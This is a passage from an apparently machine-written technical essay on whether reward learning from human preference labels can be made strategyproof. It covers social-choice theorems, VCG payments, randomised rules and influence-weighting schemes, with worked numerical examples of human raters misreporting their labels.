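These losses are far from the worst case, but they depend on the fitted weights. On the Moral Machine data, with a sample of 200 participants, the weights predicted held-out choices only slightly better than a coin toss. Errors in the weights can make people look more divided than they are, so some of the 41.8% may come from estimation error. The food dataset has only 19 participants. Averages also hide individual losses. On Community Alignment, some of the 2,387 raters were worse off than under coin tossing with each of the three methods: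 random dictatorship, the welfare-maximising policy and the pooled fit.

### When the pooled fit is strategyproof

The most surprising result of Wojtowicz and colleagues concerns the ordinary pooled fit. It is strategyproof under three conditions:

- an honest rater always marks the response she prefers
- the deployed system faces the same pairs as the raters did, in the same proportions
- the system answers each pair with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts

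This follows from the likelihood equations, which match expected wins to observed wins when both are weighted by the features. Since rewards are linear in the features, every rater gets the same expected utility as if the system answered each pair by copying a randomly drawn rater's label. A false label therefore makes the system more likely to copy an answer the rater dislikes, and it gains her nothing on other pairs.

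This seems to contradict the example in which the fifth rater gained from two false labels. To check, suppose she values B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, and the deployed system is given the six pairs equally often. Each response's share of the system's answers then equals its share of the 30 wins.

With honest labels, her average utility is (2 × 11 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 5) / 30 = 1.9, which is 0.40 more than coin tossing would give her. With the two false labels, it falls to (2 × 9 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 6) / 30 = 1.8, or 0.30 more than coin tossing. She had already marked B as the winner of all its pairs, so she couldn't raise its share. The false labels only moved wins from A to C and D, both of which she likes less.

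Her lie helped her in the original example because the developer always served the top response. Her labels and the pooled fit were the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell whether a reward model is strategyproof without knowing how the system will use it.

The protection also depends on the other conditions. If the raters compared all six pairs but users only face the choice between A and B, the false labels raise B's chance from 44% to 55%, so lying benefits the rater again. She can also still gain by lying in the earlier example with a presentation prompt and a coding prompt, because warmth was the only feature and her reward wasn't linear in it.

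The result also reverses under the sampling standard of honesty. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if every rater labels the same mix of pairs, a rater always gains by exaggerating. Doubling her weights helps her, tripling them helps her more, and no report is best. In the limit she always marks the response she prefers, which is perfectly honest by the everyday standard.

### How the strength of optimisation changes the incentive

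A chatbot generates one response out of a great many, rather than choosing between two ready-made ones. The incentive then depends on the strength of optimisation, β, which engineers often express as the temperature 1/β. Suppose that the policy chooses among all four responses at once, each equally likely under the starting model. The fifth rater's expected utility is then as follows.

| β | Temperature | Honest labels | Two false labels |
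|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.28 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.08 | 2.90 |

The lie starts to benefit her at a β of about 1.9. It raises B relative to A, but it also raises C and D relative to both. At β = 1, the lie increases her chance of getting C or D from 20% to 30%, which outweighs what she gains from B. At β = 10, C and D have almost no chance whether or not she lies, so what matters to her is whether A or B comes first. In this example, harder optimisation turns a lie that leaves her worse off into one that leaves her much better off.

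Raters can still gain by lying when optimisation is weak. Even at β = 1, the false labels raise B's chance from 35% to 39%, which benefits a rater who cares almost only about B. The result about pairs doesn't rule this out, because the policy is choosing among four responses.

The false labels also raise the chance of D, her last choice, at every value of β. A rater who finds D bad enough would therefore never give them. Under Gibbard's definition, they are still a successful manipulation because they benefit some raters with her ranking. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* studies a more lenient definition, under which a misreport is a manipulation only if it leads to a better lottery for every utility function that fits the ranking. A large class of score-based rules meets this condition.

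By the weaker definition, the fifth rater's lie doesn't count as manipulation even at β = 10, where it raises her utility from 2.08 to 2.90 and the combined chance of C and D is only about 0.02%. The definition seems too lenient for reward learning, because a rater knows her own utilities and has no reason to care whether the lie would also benefit someone else with the same ranking. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) studies intermediate definitions, which consider only a restricted set of utility functions.

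### Adding randomness to limit the gain

A developer can also add randomness deliberately. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, prove that for any deterministic voting rule, there is a randomised rule that approximates it and is approximately strategyproof.

We can see how this works with the Borda count. Suppose 1,000 raters each label all six pairs of four responses, and let s be a response's average number of wins per rater. The developer serves each response with a probability proportional to e^(βs). One rater can change a response's wins by at most 3, so she can change s by at most 0.003, whatever the others report. No probability can then change by more than a factor of e^(2 × 0.003 × β). If her utilities lie between 0 and 1, she can gain at most

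e^(0.006β) − 1

With β = 5, the bound is about 0.03, so the rule is ε-strategyproof with ε = 0.03. With β = 100, the bound is 0.82, which is a very weak guarantee.

When β is small, the policy serves lower-scoring outcomes fairly often. If A leads B by 0.3 wins per rater, then β = 5 makes A only about 4.5 times as likely as B. But the bound on a rater's gain shrinks as the number of raters grows. With 100,000 raters, a developer could set β to 100 and still limit the gain to about 0.006, and the policy would almost never serve B. This limit holds whatever the other raters report, whereas the low odds that one rater changes the winner of a deterministic rule depend on those reports.

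The pooled fit offers similar protection when the fitted scores are close together. It offers less when the raters nearly agree, because a few false labels can greatly lower the score of a response that has hardly ever lost. A penalty on large scores would limit these drops.

None of this gives much protection against a coordinated group. If 50 of the 1,000 raters misreport together, they can change s by 0.15. At β = 5 the same calculation limits the gain to 3.5, which rules nothing out because no rater's utility can rise by more than 1.

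## The assumption that no money changes hands

In the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rater who successfully misreports her preferences gets a better outcome for free. If the developer can charge her for changing the outcome, there are truthful rules without a dictator, even when raters may hold any preferences and the policy always gives the same response.

Economists usually analyse such charges with quasi-linear utility. Write v_i(y) for the amount of money that response y is worth to rater i, and t_i for what she pays. Her utility is then

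v_i(y) − t_i

If t_i is negative, she receives money. The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to her regardless of which response the developer serves or how much she has already paid.

### Charging raters for the loss they cause others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule takes its name from three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. The developer asks each rater for her values, serves the response y* with the highest total, and charges each rater the loss that her report causes the others:

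t_i = max over y of Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y*)

We can try this on the two raters from the earlier example, where fitting each rater separately rewards misreporting. Response A is worth 1/2 to each rater, while response B is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. We treat these values as dollar amounts.

If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 against 3/4 for B. A would also have won without rater 1, so she pays nothing and keeps the 1/2 that A is worth to her. If she exaggerates to make B win, rater 2 loses 1/2, so rater 1 has to pay 1/2. B is worth 3/4 to her, which leaves her with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, half of what she gets by being honest.

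Rater 2 pays 1/4, because without him the developer would have served B, which is worth 1/4 more to rater 1 than A. That leaves him a net gain of 1/4. If he avoided the charge by claiming not to care, he would get B, which is worth nothing to him.

To see why honesty is always best, substitute the charge into rater i's utility:

v_i(y*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y*) − max over y of Σ_{j≠i} v_j(y)

Her report can't affect the last term, so she wants the response with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reported values. If she reports honestly, the developer will choose that response, even if the others are lying.

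The worst-case loss of welfare also disappears. In the case behind the 1/k bound, the dictator valued A at 1 and B at 0.99, while each of the other four raters valued A at 0 and B at 1. Under VCG, she would have to pay 4 to get A instead of B, for a gain of 0.01, so the developer can serve B without giving her a reason to lie.

### Roberts' theorem

In 1979, Kevin Roberts worked out which other rules payments can make truthful. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, describe his theorem as the counterpart of Gibbard–Satterthwaite for quasi-linear utility. Suppose there are at least three responses, a deterministic rule can return each of them, and a rater may attach any amount of money, positive or negative, to any response. If some system of payments makes the rule strategyproof, the rule is an affine maximiser. This means that there are weights λ_i, none negative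 and not all zero, and a fixed bonus c_y for each response, such that the rule always serves a response with the highest value of

Σ_i λ_i v_i(y) + c_y

VCG as described above weights raters equally and gives no option a bonus. A developer who prefers B could give it a bonus of 0.3, so that B beats A by 1.05 to 1. The charges then have to count the bonus as if it were another rater's value. Rater 1 pays 0.2 and keeps 0.55, whereas she would keep 0.5 if she misreported to get A.

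MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off rater, isn't an affine maximiser, so no system of payments can make honest reporting every rater's best strategy if values are unrestricted and the policy is deterministic.

We can recover the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by setting all payments to zero. Under an affine maximiser, any rater with a positive weight can get any response by reporting a high enough value for it. If she pays nothing for this, she will exaggerate whenever an honest report wouldn't get her favourite. To make honesty optimal, the rule must therefore always give every such rater her favourite when she is honest, which is impossible if two of them have different favourites. The rule must then be a dictatorship, in which one rater has all the weight and every response has the same bonus, since unequal bonuses would sometimes force her to exaggerate to get her favourite.

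Payments can avoid the original impossibility result. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (Nehama, 2019) notes that the result still holds if raters report how strongly they feel but pay nothing.

Roberts' theorem also has assumptions that may fail. Mishra and Sen give an example of a truthful rule that isn't an affine maximiser, with two participants, three outcomes and all values between 0 and 1. Reward learning usually limits the size of rewards, so such rules might exist there too. But Mishra and Sen also prove that a truthful rule that treats all responses alike must maximise a weighted sum of values, even when each rater's values are confined to an interval. When only some preferences are possible, there are many more truthful rules, including the medians for single-peaked preferences.

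### Groups that share the cost of a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply affine maximisers to language models. They imagine several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that commission one fine-tuned model and share its cost. Each group reports its number of members, w_i, and a complete reward model, scaled so that its rewards are never negative and either sum to 1 or have a maximum of 1. The provider then looks for the policy π that maximises

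Σ_i w_i v_i(π) − D(π)

where v_i(π) is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the policy and D(π) is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty depends on the policy but on nobody's report, so it acts as a (negative) bonus. Each group pays the loss it causes to the rest of this sum, including the penalty.

Suppose two groups have one member each, and the starting model is equally likely to give A or B. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 1/2. Group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight 1, the trained model gives A 38% of the time if both groups report honestly. If group 1 instead reports that B is worth 0, this rises to 50%.

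| Group 1's report on B | Chance of A | Value to group 1 | Payment | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (honest) | 38% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 0 (false) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, the lie in this example works in general. Suppose a group likes some responses better than others but gives every response a positive reward, and the trained model gives every response some probability. The group then gains by understating the reward of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. If the lowest reward is already zero, the group can still gain by misreporting under a condition that they argue will usually hold.

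With the payments, each group's dominant strategy is to report both its reward model and its size honestly. No group ever receives money, and no honest group ends up with a negative net value. For common penalties, including Kullback–Leibler, any other truthful payment system differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the reward models contain errors of up to ε, a group of w_i members can gain at most 2w_iε by misreporting its reward model.

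The payments take a lot of computation. To find out how much worse off a group made the others, the provider needs to know which model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, but this loses the strict guarantee because the checkpoints depend on the group's report. Shorter extra runs keep the guarantee but may make the payments negative.

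They tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B on two tasks. In one, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the other, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other cared about their general quality. The groups were simulated, with sizes of 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3, and the provider chose from a fixed set of blends of models that were each trained on a single reward. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by exaggerating its size or reporting a reward model that penalised what the other group wanted. With payments, reporting honestly was the group's best option in every case.

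The result without payments is useful because it shows that simple lies can benefit whoever tells them when real language models are involved. The result with payments is less informative because the theory guarantees it when the set of models is fixed in advance, and there were no human participants who could misunderstand the charges.

### Influence as a currency

Nehama argues that VCG depends on the designer's ability to fine each participant on some continuous scale. The scale may differ between participants, so they don't all have to be fined in the same currency. Some researchers have proposed using a rater's future influence in place of money.

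Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest this because they expect billing raters to be complicated. Training runs over many rounds. In each round, every rater reports a probability that one response is better than another, and the developer trains on the weighted average of the reports. After deployment, the developer learns from users' experience which response was better, recorded as an outcome of 1 or 0. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

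1 − α · (report − outcome)²

where α is a small positive number and the squared error is an average over the round's prompts.

Suppose a rater believes that the outcome will be 1 with probability q and reports r. Her expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when r = q, so honesty maximises her expected weight. Other penalties may not have this property. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a rater gets a weight of 1 if her error is at most 0.2, 0.5 if it is larger but at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If her belief is 0.6 and she reports it, her expected weight is 0.3. Reporting 0.8 instead raises it to 0.6.

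Both papers assume that raters want as much total weight as possible. But a rater who cares about the policy wants weight only to influence the policy. Suppose two raters have equal weights, and the first wants the average report to be 0.6 while the second reports 0.2. If the first reports 0.6, the average is 0.4. If she reports 1, the average is 0.6. With α = 0.1, this lowers her expected weight in the next round by less than 2%. In the last round she loses nothing by it, because her weight will not be used again.

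The same assumption explains why Hao and Duan concluded in 2024 that the median isn't truthful. Their raters want the developer to pick their own report as the median, whereas Moulin's raters want a result close to their ideal and report honestly under the same rule.

The scheme also needs an outcome that the developer can check. The 2026 paper uses questions such as whether a road was congested, which sensors can answer later. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks lack this verification. If the check is wrong with probability at most ε, the best report differs from the honest one by at most ε. But no sensor can determine whether a warm answer is better than a blunt one. If the developer uses what most users prefer as the outcome, a rater does best by predicting the majority's choice, even if she prefers the other answer.

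Hao and Duan measure success by comparing the system's squared error with that of the most accurate rater. They prove that over T rounds with N raters, the total difference is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With five raters, this bound averages about 0.27 per round over 100 rounds and 0.027 over 10,000. In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. The scheme therefore comes close to a dictatorship of the best forecaster. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, but it would discard most raters' views if the raters wanted different things.

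The 2026 paper also describes fine-tuning GPT-2 models to tell whether a radio channel was busy, using reports based on radio receivers' measurements. The scheme did better than the five alternatives tested. The experiment can't show whether human raters would value weight enough to report honestly.

### Raters who expect to be paid

Developers normally pay raters. They can still use VCG, because they can add any payment that doesn't depend on a rater's own report without giving her a new reason to lie. If both raters in the two-rater case receive a fee of 1/4, rater 1 ends up with 1/4 in cash and rater 2 with nothing. An honest rater's charge never exceeds her gain from the change in outcome, so a fee large enough to cover that gain ensures that she never has to pay.

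A worse problem is that many hired raters have no personal stake in the policy. Suppose a doctor labels medical answers for a system she will never use. She gains nothing from any answer, so under VCG she loses money whenever her labels change the outcome at others' expense. Her best strategy is to report that she is indifferent, which is true of her own stake but gives the developer none of the expertise it wanted from her.

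Other payments may suit her better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to peer-prediction methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, which use payments to elicit honest subjective answers that nobody can check directly. The payment also has to outweigh whatever a rater with a stake in the outcome could gain by steering the policy.

### Wealth and budgets

VCG maximises the total that raters are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. In the Pell Grant example, suppose each of the 80 customers with high incomes would pay $2 to leave the information out. The 20 with low incomes need it badly but can afford only $5 each. Although everyone is honest, the developer leaves it out, because the total for leaving it out is $160 and the total for including it is $100.

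A limited budget can also make honesty a bad strategy. Suppose A is worth $10 to a rater, B $6 and C nothing, and she has $3 to spend. The other raters' values total $0 for A, $3 for B and $5 for C. If she is honest, the developer serves A and charges her $5, which she can't pay. If she claims that A is worthless to her, the developer serves B and charges her $2, which leaves her $4 better off than she would be with C.

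Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, show how much depends on excluding such cases. They call a rater's utility parallel if the extra amount she would pay for A over B stays the same however much she has to pay for B, within the range of prices she might accept. Suppose raters may have any quasi-linear utility or one particular utility that isn't parallel. Suppose also that a deterministic, strategyproof rule can return any of at least three outcomes, never pays raters, and never leaves an honest rater worse off than if she got her least favourite outcome for free. They prove that the rule must be a fixed-price dictatorship, in which one rater chooses the outcome she likes best, given a fixed price for each.

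This result is nearly the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with prices added. But if raters' utilities are almost quasi-linear, the gains from misreporting under VCG may be small, and the result does not bound those gains.

### What happens to the money

VCG usually collects more than it pays out. In the two-rater case, the developer is left with rater 2's payment of 1/4. Returning it to the raters can give them a new reason to lie, even though it seems fair.

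Suppose the developer splits the money equally, so rater 1 receives 1/8. If she reports that B is worth 0.99 to her instead of 0.75, A still wins, by 1 to 0.99. But rater 2 now seems to make her 0.49 worse off, so he has to pay that much, and her share rises to almost 1/4. To avoid this, the developer has to keep the money, give it to someone outside the group, or base each rater's refund only on the others' reports.

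### Raters who work together

The guarantee covers only a rater who acts alone. Suppose raters 1 and 2 each value B at $1 and A at nothing, while rater 3 values A at $10 and B at nothing. If all three report honestly, A wins. If raters 1 and 2 each claim that B is worth $20 to them, B wins by $40 to $10. Neither has to pay anything, because the other's report alone would have made B win by $20 to $10. The total value of the outcome falls from $10 to $2.

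Two raters can do this no matter how many honest raters there are, as long as the developer accepts large enough reports. A limit on reported values would force them to recruit more people. On a platform with anonymous users, one person with two accounts could do it alone. Hao and Duan point out that the median, by contrast, resists coordinated groups when preferences are single-peaked along one dimension.

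### From labels to dollars

VCG requires values in money, but raters usually give pairwise labels. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) estimate these values from the labels. Their main application is a local electricity market in which households compare options for shifting their energy use. The planner fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each household's labels and uses the estimated costs to compute VCG payments. With K comparisons per household and d features, the gain from misreporting is, with high probability, at most of the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithms.

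This result requires the planner to know how noisy each household's choices are. Landolt and colleagues model the probability of choosing one option over another as σ(β_i · difference in utility), where utility is in money, and assume that β_i is known. (This β_i measures how consistently a person chooses and is unrelated to the strength of optimisation.) If a rater picks B over A 73% of the time, β_i times the difference is 1. Her labels would be the same whether the difference was $1 with β_i = 1 or 10 cents with β_i = 10.

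A developer could try to measure β_i by attaching money to the options, for example by asking a rater to choose between B alone and A with 20 cents added. Her answers would then have to reflect what she would really accept. *Aggregation* warns that choices can also reflect habit, fatigue or context, so the estimate might not hold for her other labels.

A wrong β_i can leave a rater worse off for labelling honestly. Suppose rater 1 in the two-rater case is three times as consistent as the developer assumes. Her honest labels make B seem to be worth 3/4 more to her than A, when the true difference is 1/4. The developer serves B and charges her 1/2, which leaves her with 1/4. She would keep 1/2 if she deliberately labelled less consistently. A rater who is honest in the everyday sense and always marks B over A faces a more extreme version of this problem, because the developer would infer from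 her labels that she would pay almost any price for B.
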